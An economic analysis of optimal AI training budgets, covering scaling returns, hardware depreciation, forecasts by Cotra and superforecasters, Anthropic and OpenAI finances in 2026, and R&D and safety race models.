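Models' ability to do longer tasks still has to translate into money. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time taken by 6.3 percent. Each year of model progress cut it by 8 percent, with 56 percent of that gain coming from compute and the rest from better algorithms.

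A saving of 6.3 percent on the $8.46 trillion of US wages paid for work within AI's reach is worth about $530 billion a year. If the developer kept a tenth of that for one year before rivals caught up, each tenfold increase in project spending would bring it $53 billion. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion would cost only $9 billion, but going from $10 billion to $100 billion would cost $90 billion for the same $53 billion. If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount V, the best budget is V ÷ ln 10, or 43 percent of V, which here is $23 billion. Doubling the value of success therefore doubles the budget, unlike in the running example.

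The result is close to the $24 billion a year that Anthropic may now be spending on training, but the match is mostly luck, because the tenth and the one year are guesses. The experiment probably understates the value of larger models. Participants used a plain chat window for tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Larger models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work, so the users may have limited the quality. A system that did the whole job could be worth much more.

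On the other hand, a technical improvement may bring in little money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. A better model fetches a higher price per token, but a larger one costs more to train and run. Hao and Merrill take training compute to be growing fivefold a year. By their formula, this growth can be profitable only if customers will pay roughly 70 percent more when quality doubles, with quality defined as the inverse of the model's error in predicting text.

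The units seem mismatched, because fivefold is the growth in computing operations, while the formula limits growth in dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the formula implies that customers must pay at least about 50 percent more when quality doubles. This is a minimum because the formula gives only an upper limit on profitable growth. The model also leaves out competition and the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement.

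### Delay and ageing hardware

The prize is worth less if success takes longer. At a discount rate of 10 percent, each year of delay lowers the best budget in the running example by $19 billion. A five-year delay reduces the prize to $621 billion, the best budget to $227 billion, and the break-even ceiling to $588 billion, down from $993 billion.

The developer would probably wait several years between investing and earning revenue. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Customers then have to adopt the system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after a system as capable as "a country of geniuses", but that it could conceivably take five years.

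Meanwhile the hardware loses value, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a one-year-old chip would cost 67 percent of its original price, and matching that of a three-year-old chip would cost 30 percent.

Companies write their chips off more slowly than this. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Rajgopal (2026) in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*. Burry thinks the chips' true useful life is two to three years. Fortune (2026) presents a similar argument, that a chip's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. The chipmaker Nvidia defends an estimate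 of four to six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers while Meta lengthened its estimate, according to the National Law Review.

Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, points out that rental prices for older chips are evidence against the shortest estimates of chips' useful life. However, a shortage may be partly responsible for those prices, and they could fall once supply catches up. Rajgopal adds that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that buying it was worthwhile.

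If chips last three years instead of six, the hardware cost of a training run doubles. In the running example, where hardware makes up half of K, this raises K to $300 billion and the best budget to $361 billion, but lowers the chance of success to 70 percent and the expected gain to $339 billion.

Cheaper chips next year are also a reason to wait. If the whole cost were chips, waiting a year would lower K to $134 billion. The expected gain, discounted at 10 percent for the year's delay, would rise from $478 billion to $542 billion. Real projects would save less, because staff and buildings don't get cheaper at that rate. A rival might also win the prize in the meantime.

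### Why a huge prize does not justify any spending

A budget for transformative AI can be too large, however valuable the technology would be. The size of the prize determines how much an extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth, but the best budget also depends on how many points the money buys. If the prize in the running example were a hundred times as large, at $100 trillion, the best budget would be $1.24 trillion, less than four times what it was before.

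Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". If both claims hold, there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The logic is sound if the second premise is true. Each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If that unit doubled the system's value, later dollars would bring in less than earlier ones, so there would be a best budget. If it multiplied the value by more than ten, each dollar would bring in more than the last, and the developer should spend all the money it could get.

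Recent revenue gives this argument some support. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that its compute spending grows fourfold a year. But better algorithms, cheaper chips and wider adoption also raised revenue, so the comparison overstates what spending achieved. Altman's premise also concerns value to society, and the developer keeps only part of that value. Altman observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so a developer with a lead has little time to charge for it. The increase in spending also can't go on forever. Amodei points out that compute is tripling every year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10 to 20 percent.

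A developer also has to avoid buying so much compute that an overoptimistic forecast would bankrupt it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei explained why Anthropic had not bought as much compute as its forecasts might seem to justify. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But developers reserve data centres one to two years ahead, and committing to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years would cost $5 trillion. If revenue then turned out to be $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. So far, revenue has grown faster than the tenfold rate, which would have brought it to about $42 billion a year by mid-August. The actual rate in the third quarter was $68 billion a year, but it would still have to rise almost fifteenfold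 to support such a purchase.

Amodei also asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel, the host, replied that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. The running example has no competitor. Raising its total budget from $300 billion to $1 trillion would increase the chance of success from 78 to 99 percent. That increase is worth $216 billion, less than a third of the extra $700 billion it would cost.

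The argument for unlimited spending is strongest when a developer can spend in small steps and stop as soon as it succeeds. In the running example, each further $2 billion buys about a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion prize, however much the developer has already lost, so it should never give up. On average it would succeed after spending $200 billion, for an expected gain of $800 billion, compared with $478 billion if it had to commit the whole budget in advance. In practice, repeated failure would suggest the task is harder than the developer thought, and at some point the next step would no longer be worth its cost. The steps are also far larger than $2 billion when developers have to reserve data centres years ahead.

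## How returns on earlier systems change the next budget

A developer can often try a method on a small scale before paying for the full version. Suppose a project costs $300 billion and pays $1 trillion if its method works, but the method has only a 10 percent chance of working. The expected payoff is $100 billion, so a developer that had to commit the whole sum at the start would lose $200 billion on average and should turn the project down. Now suppose a $10 billion pilot would reveal whether the method works. Nine times in ten, the developer loses $10 billion and stops. One time in ten, it goes on to spend the $300 billion and collects the $1 trillion. The expected gain is

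0.1 × ($1,000 billion − $300 billion) − $10 billion = $60 billion.

The pilot is valuable because it lets the developer walk away after a bad result, even though it doesn't make the method more likely to work. Economists call this kind of choice a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at a fixed price. The developer should be willing to pay up to $70 billion for the pilot, since it can then decide whether to start the main project with better information.

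Some methods work in a small pilot but fail at large scale. If a method that doesn't work passes the pilot with probability f, the expected gain falls to $60 billion − f × $270 billion, which is negative once f exceeds 22 percent. The plan also loses money on average if the developer must sign non-cancellable contracts for more than 22 percent of the main project before it sees the pilot's result.

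AI developers commit large sums early. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Shorter contracts let a developer change its plans sooner but cost more. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and said in its filing that this costs significantly more than comparable multi-year capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). After a bad result, a developer could still use the machines to try another method or to serve customers with its existing models, so the commitment would not be entirely wasted.

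### What a success changes

In AI, the previous model usually serves as the pilot, and it also earns money. A good result changes what the board believes about the next model. In the running example, a 50 percent chance that the approach could never work reduced the best budget to $183 billion. If an earlier system removed this doubt, the best budget would rise to $322 billion.

Sales also bring in cash. Cash doesn't change the best budget, which depends only on the prize and on how spending affects the chance of success. But outsiders know less than the developer about that chance, so they may refuse to fund a project that is worth funding. With cash from sales, the developer can fund the project without having to convince them.

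Investors who see a success will also pay more for a share of the next attempt. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in mid-2026, and by October Tully was reporting an expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion for its stock-market listing, which was expected to raise about $100 billion. Raising that much would mean selling about a twentieth of the company, rather than the tenth it would have taken at the mid-2026 valuation.

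Finally, a capable model can do some of the work of building its successor, which makes the research itself cheaper.

### Cotra's forecast of spending

In a 2020 report, Cotra forecast how much developers would pay for a single training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the reasoning behind that forecast.

Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. The largest unreleased runs had probably cost $2–8 million when Cotra was writing, so spending would have to double about every six months. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace of growth and the resources of companies such as Google. Cotra also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that had to show only promising research results or modest commercial value.

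For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that a developer had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. The forecast then went as follows:

1. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion or more in cash. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had over $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had over $50 billion.
2. Their market values were about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for such a project, adding $100–500 billion.
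3. These companies would grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving, so by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project.
4. The whole project, including staff, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run.
5. A developer would therefore be willing and able to pay about $100 billion for the final run by 2040.

Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years but used 2.5 years in the model, expecting growth to slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1 percent of GDP.

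Returns on earlier systems affect this forecast only through the companies' size and borrowing power. The forecast does not depend on how much money the $1 billion model makes. In 2022 Cotra thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 had become a little less likely because technology shares had fallen sharply.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. About thirty of them forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024 and about $300 million by 2050, which implies that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

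Many participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had worked backwards from what companies could afford. Participants who expected low spending argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, that Google and Meta were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Others argued that competition between rich companies would push spending up, and a few thought AI's effects on the economy or on AI research could raise it with no clear limit.

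The disagreement matters a lot for forecasts of transformative AI. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, and its median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to the delay than any other input.

### Davidson's trigger for investment

Tom Davidson published a new version of Cotra's model in 2023. In his version, investment grows at a moderate pace until AI can visibly do enough valuable work. Companies and governments then realise what the technology is worth and increase their spending faster. This resembles the $10 billion pilot, except that every potential investor sees the result. The model also lets AI speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2043, ten years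 earlier than Cotra's.

### How the forecasts have done

In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's models with data and projections from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten, which reviewed the comparison in 2026, concluded that both had been close on spending growth and the price of computing. But they greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting training efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year when it was tripling. Because of this and smaller errors elsewhere, they expected effective compute, which counts both more computing and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

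| | Cost of the largest training run | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | 2 to 2.5 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | 8.4 years |
| Public estimates | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About 1 year, from GPT-4 to July 2026 |

If the largest training run around the end of 2024 cost $300 million, Cotra's forecast was about three times too high and the superforecasters' was about nine times too low. By mid-2026 the record cost of a training run had reached roughly the level that the superforecasters' forecasts implied for 2050. The superforecasters finished just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they still had two more years of evidence than Cotra.

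Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025 already looks slow. If the largest training run cost $500 million in mid-2026 and the cost kept doubling every year, it would pass $100 billion in early 2034, six years earlier than Cotra forecast.

Spending around the final run has grown even more. Cotra's path implies a final run of about $1.4 billion in 2026, and so a project of at most $14 billion. OpenAI's yearly compute budget is $50 billion and Anthropic's is almost $40 billion. Each budget covers more than one project, but both are far larger than $14 billion.

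Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 has proved more accurate, although it may be low for the leading developers. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, research computing alone cost four to ten times as much as the final runs, with OpenAI's ratio the highest. In theory, companies that are catching up should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's do not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

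The evidence for Davidson's trigger is mixed. Five large US technology companies increased their capital spending by about 70 percent in 2025 and were forecast to double it in 2026, so investment sped up as AI became more useful. But the cost of the largest known training run has grown more slowly since GPT-4 than before. The extra money seems to have gone mainly into experiments and data centres rather than larger final training runs, unless the most expensive runs are missing from the data. Competition could also explain much of the acceleration in spending.

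### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Neither Cotra nor the superforecasters could know how much the models would earn. Anthropic's filing and reports of OpenAI's results to investors now give some evidence. The Anthropic figures below come from Rijo and from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and the OpenAI figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

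| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | Anthropic's adjusted result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$0.6 billion | $5.7 billion | not given |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$2.2 billion | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$2.5 billion | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion |

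Adjusted results leave out share-based pay. Anthropic's also leave out donations, including a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for matching its employees' gifts. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion that quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so its full operating loss was at least $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's net losses, $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, look far worse than its operating results. Most of these losses come from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes also gain value, and the company must record the increase as a loss. These charges came to $72.4 billion in the first half, but they reflect investors' growing confidence and used no cash. The business has improved only recently, since Anthropic had an operating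 loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic's lead would be smaller under OpenAI's method. The choice of method should barely affect operating results, because a company that counts the partner's share as revenue also counts it as a cost.

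### Whether past models have paid for themselves

A developer's operating loss includes the cost of developing future models, so it doesn't show that earlier models were unprofitable. To judge the earlier models, one has to add that cost back.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.86 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, which notes that this covers more than serving customers. Suppose research took between 40 and 60 percent, or $3.9–5.9 billion. Adding that and the donation charge back to the operating loss leaves $5.4–7.4 billion, which is roughly what Anthropic would have earned in the quarter, after paying all its staff, if it had bought no computing for research. At the same split, its research computing for the first half of the year cost $3.6–5.4 billion, so one quarter of these earnings would have more than repaid it.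 GPT-5, by comparison, would have needed about ten months to repay four months of OpenAI's research.

Anthropic has also used little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026.

But these earnings depend on new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If the company stopped research, its profit would jump for a quarter or two, and then customers would start leaving for competitors' newer models. Much of the research budget is therefore a recurring cost of staying in business, like replacing worn-out machines. That cost is rising. Under the same assumption, Anthropic spent more on research computing in the third quarter than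 in the whole first half.

OpenAI's results are weaker. Its president put compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. The company's adjusted loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it would have broken even without research computing only if research had taken nearly nine-tenths of that average. Revenue from OpenAI's models probably did not cover the company's costs other than research computing, although those costs include research staff. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion.

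OpenAI's finances show signs of improvement. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from about $1.50 in the second, and its business from corporate customers doubled. But the headline figures that investors see can be unreliable. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

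Good past returns don't guarantee that a much larger budget will pay off. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter but 47 percent in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The ratio of revenue to compute costs also fell from 2.08 to 1.72, mainly because of expensive short-term capacity.

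At a revenue-to-spending ratio of 1.72, the roughly $105 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to spend through 2030 would require about $180 billion of annual revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would reach that level in the second quarter of 2027. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take until early 2029. Williams (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments.

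### AI that makes research cheaper

A developer can also profit from a model by using it to build the next one. In the running example, if an earlier system halved K, the measure of how hard the task is, from $200 billion to $100 billion, the developer's expected gain would rise from $478 billion to $670 billion. The earlier system would therefore be worth $192 billion to its developer even if it earned no revenue.

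Cheaper research can reduce the best budget, which in this case falls from $322 billion to $230 billion. But if K started at $800 billion, halving it would raise the best budget from $179 billion to $367 billion, and the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent. AI that speeds up research should therefore raise spending most where success still looks unlikely.

The gain is smaller if AI can do only part of the work. Suppose half of K pays for researchers' time and half for computing. A system that halved only the cost of researchers' time would lower K to $150 billion and raise the expected gain by $87 billion, less than half as much. Computing for experiments is a large part of the leading developers' costs, so their savings depend on whether AI can also choose better experiments and waste fewer.

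Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. Rijo reports that by 2 November, Anthropic was telling investors it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the definition. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so investors still have to trust the company about part of the return.

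A developer benefits from a system that makes research cheaper only if it keeps spending on research. If it stopped building new models, it could go on selling the old ones for a few months, but it would lose the savings on research. Those savings grow as AI gets better at research, so a developer gives up more by stopping.

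## How rivals change the budget

In the running example, the best budget for a developer with no rivals is $322 billion. A rival can lower or raise that figure. If both developers succeed, they will compete on price, so each expects a smaller prize and has reason to spend less. If the first to succeed takes nearly the whole prize, each has reason to spend more, because every extra dollar also improves its odds of being first. An established company has a further reason to spend more, because a rival's success could destroy its existing business.

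### When several developers succeed

Suppose two developers each face the running example's curve and succeed or fail independently. If only one succeeds, it collects the full $1 trillion, but if both do, price competition leaves each with $100 billion. If the rival's chance of success is q, success is worth $1,000 billion − q × $900 billion on average. Each developer's best budget is then $174 billion, nearly half less than it would spend without a rival, and its chance of success is 58 percent. Together the two spend $348 billion, slightly more than a single developer would, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 82 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single developer.

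If price competition left the successful developers with nothing, their combined spending would be exactly $322 billion, however many there were. Sah and Stiglitz reached the same kind of result in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, using a model where firms choose how many projects to run and how much effort to put into each. They also found that the market does less research than would be best for society.

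d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet show that more competition can raise research spending when competition is soft but lower it when competition is already tough. Tougher competition lowers profit margins, which discourages research, but it also leaves the market to fewer firms, which makes success more attractive. In *Power Couple?*, two competing developers both build at the frontier if the market is large enough to leave them decent margins.

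### What an established company stands to lose

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from the same invention, because the new product replaces one that already makes money. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, it gains P′ − P, while a newcomer who takes over the market gains P′. If a company's current product is worth $300 billion, replacing it with a $1 trillion system adds only $700 billion. With the running example's curve, the company's best budget falls from $322 billion to $251 billion.

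Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not turn it into a widely available chatbot, possibly because a chatbot might have drawn people away from its search engine. Its managers instead cited the risk to the company's reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had declared a "code red" over the threat to search.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could make the invention. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens when a newcomer could make it instead. The monopolist then compares winning with losing, rather than with carrying on as before. Suppose the old product and the new system are worth $1 trillion together if one company owns both. If a newcomer owns the new system, competition leaves the newcomer with $700 billion and the former monopolist with $100 billion. The monopolist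 therefore gains $900 billion by winning instead of losing, while the newcomer gains only $700 billion. If the biggest spender is sure to win, the monopolist will outspend the newcomer.

In symbols, let M be the profit of a company that owns both products, and let D₁ and D₂ be what the established company and the newcomer earn if they compete. The established company is willing to spend more whenever

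M − D₁ > D₂, or M > D₁ + D₂.

This holds whenever competition destroys some of the profit. It can hold even if the established company is worse at research.

In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that this result holds only if the winner cannot sell its patent. If the newcomer could sell to the established company, the two could share the $200 billion that competition would have destroyed. Whoever was better at research would then win the race. In AI, an established company could similarly buy a successful laboratory or an exclusive licence to its models, although competition authorities might block the deal.

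Gilbert and Newbery's argument is also weaker for transformative AI than for an ordinary product, because a transformative system might make the old product worthless. A newcomer that won would then earn the full $1 trillion, and both companies would have the same amount to gain from winning. The biggest spender is also not sure to win. Until somebody succeeds, the established company keeps earning from its old product, so it has less reason than a newcomer to hurry.

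### A contest for $1 trillion

The simplest model of a race gives the whole prize to one developer and makes each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. If a developer spends x and all developers together spend X, its expected gain is R × x/X − x. An extra dollar raises its expected winnings by R × (X − x)/X², so the developer should stop when this equals one. With n identical developers, each spends

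x = R × (n − 1)/n².

More rivals raise total spending, but each developer spends less. For a $1 trillion prize, two developers spend $250 billion each and expect a net gain of $250 billion each. Five developers spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in all, and expect a net gain of only $40 billion each.

A rival's spending has the same mixed effect. If the rival spends $50 billion, the developer should spend $174 billion, and if the rival spends $250 billion, the developer should match it. But if the rival spends $640 billion, the developer should spend only $160 billion, and if the rival spends $1 trillion, the developer should stay out.

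This gives each developer a reason to commit to a large budget early, in the hope that rivals will cut theirs. Patently-O's *Monopoly power = R&D* (2004), which summarizes a paper by Federico Etro, describes a monopolist that stays ahead by committing to keep investing in research. The tactic doesn't help in the contest between two equal developers, where committing first to anything other than $250 billion lowers the developer's gain. But against four rivals, a developer that committed $438 billion first would lead each of them to cut its budget from $160 billion to $109 billion. Its own expected gain would rise from $40 billion to $63 billion. Anthropic's $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, most of which it can't cancel, could lead its rivals to cut their budgets, whether or not the company intended it.

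Under the contest's assumptions, somebody always wins, however little the developers spend, so a lone developer could win the prize for a dollar. In the running example, a lone developer can spend hundreds of billions and still fail.

### Patent races

Economists have studied races in which success is uncertain since the late 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each of n identical firms pays a sum at the start, which buys a random completion date. A larger payment makes an early date more likely. If h(x) is the rate of success that a payment x buys, and H is the sum of all the firms' rates, the chance that a firm has won by time t is

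h(x)/H × (1 − e^(−H×t)).

The first part is the firm's share of the total effort, as in the contest. The second is the chance that anybody has succeeded by then.

With a fixed deadline and a success rate proportional to spending, the second part becomes the running example's curve, applied to the total spending of all the developers. Loury's formula then gives these results for a $1 trillion prize:

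| Developers | Each spends | Total spending | Chance that somebody succeeds | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $322 billion | $322 billion | 80 percent | $478 billion |
| Two | $278 billion | $555 billion | 94 percent | $191 billion |
| Five | $160 billion | $800 billion | 98 percent | $36 billion |

The developers' combined gain falls from $478 billion to about $180 billion as their number rises from one to five, because much of the extra spending only takes the prize from a rival. The world may still be better off, because five competing developers come much closer than one to the best total budget, which is $921 billion for a system with a social value of $20 trillion. But the figures in the table hold only if every developer's work adds to the chance of success. If five laboratories secretly repeat the same experiments, their $800 billion raises that chance by much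 less.

In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one of Loury's assumptions and got the opposite result for each firm's spending. Their firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. As an invented example, suppose a developer's rate of success is 2 percent a year times the square root of its yearly spending in billions of dollars, so $100 billion a year buys a rate of 20 percent. With a $1 trillion prize and a discount rate of 10 percent, a developer on its own should spend $38 billion a year. Two developers should spend $59 billion a year each, and five should spend $81 billion each. Rivals increase the risk that a developer will lose the prize if it delays. They also reduce the expected total cost of spending at a high rate, because the race will probably end sooner.

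The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the example, the race lasts eight years on average with one developer and 13 months with five, so each developer's average total spending falls from $309 billion to $90 billion even though its yearly budget more than doubles. AI developers face both kinds of cost. Data-centre contracts that they can't cancel resemble Loury's upfront payment, while salaries and short-term computing resemble Lee and Wilde's running costs. The clearest signs of rivalry should therefore be higher yearly budgets and a willingness to pay extra for computing that is available immediately.

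Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also in 1980, examined a race without luck, in which the firm that spends the most always wins. If any firm can enter, only one does the research, but it has to spend nearly the whole value of the prize to keep the others out. A market with one developer can therefore be fiercely competitive. For a $1 trillion prize, the threat of entry alone could raise spending to almost $1 trillion, about three times what a developer without rivals would spend in the running example.

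### How a race affects safety

Besides spending more money, a developer can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can make this trade. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by taking less care.

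Another number, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning by an amount proportional to 1/μ, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when the level of care, s, equals μ/(e × n), capped at 1, which is full care. Teams take less care when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a dangerous system.

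The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following risks of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everybody's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. Halving e to 0.5 reduces the five-team risks to 20, 44 and 45 percent. Adding teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

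Nobody knows μ or e for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out budgets, which would fall if developers expected that a disaster might destroy the prize. If five developers each expected the winner's system to fail 60 percent of the time, a $1 trillion prize would be worth $400 billion, and their total spending in the contest would fall from $800 billion to $320 billion. Developers that underestimate the danger will therefore spend too much, as well as taking too little care.

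Some safety work also makes a product better, though Armstrong and colleagues treat care purely as a handicap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition encourages developers to fix frequent faults that put customers off, such as made-up answers, but gives them little reason to prevent rare catastrophes. Trout's evidence includes reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that studied how to control future superhuman systems. These examples fit the argument but don't show that competition was the cause.

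### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The heads of some of the largest companies have described their spending much as the race models predict. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

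In the contest model, spending too little is somewhat worse than spending too much. Against a rival that spends $250 billion, a developer loses $25 billion of expected gain if it spends $100 billion too little, and $17 billion if it spends $100 billion too much. The difference is larger for a company that can use spare machines elsewhere, as Pichai said Google can. An independent laboratory has fewer other uses for them, which is partly why Amodei worries about bankruptcy. Both executives were defending budgets they had already chosen.

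Other behaviour fits a winner-takes-all race less well. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI when it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google and Amazon also own parts of Anthropic and rent computers to it, while building competing models. A company that owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins. If one of the two developers in the contest owned a fifth of the other, the owner's best budget would fall from $250 billion to $198 billion, and the other developer's would barely change. But a company that rents computers to its rivals also earns more when they race harder, so it has a reason to keep building data centres even if it expects another company's model to win.

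Anthropic's decision to delay its next AI model tests the race models more directly. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and was not prompted by an incident. Amodei might extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the announcement came 11 days after a stock-market listing that raised $81 billion.

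Without rivals, a six-week delay would take only about $11 billion off the value of a $1 trillion prize, at a 10 percent discount rate. In a race, the delay could cost much more, because each percentage point it takes off the developer's chance of winning costs another $10 billion. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

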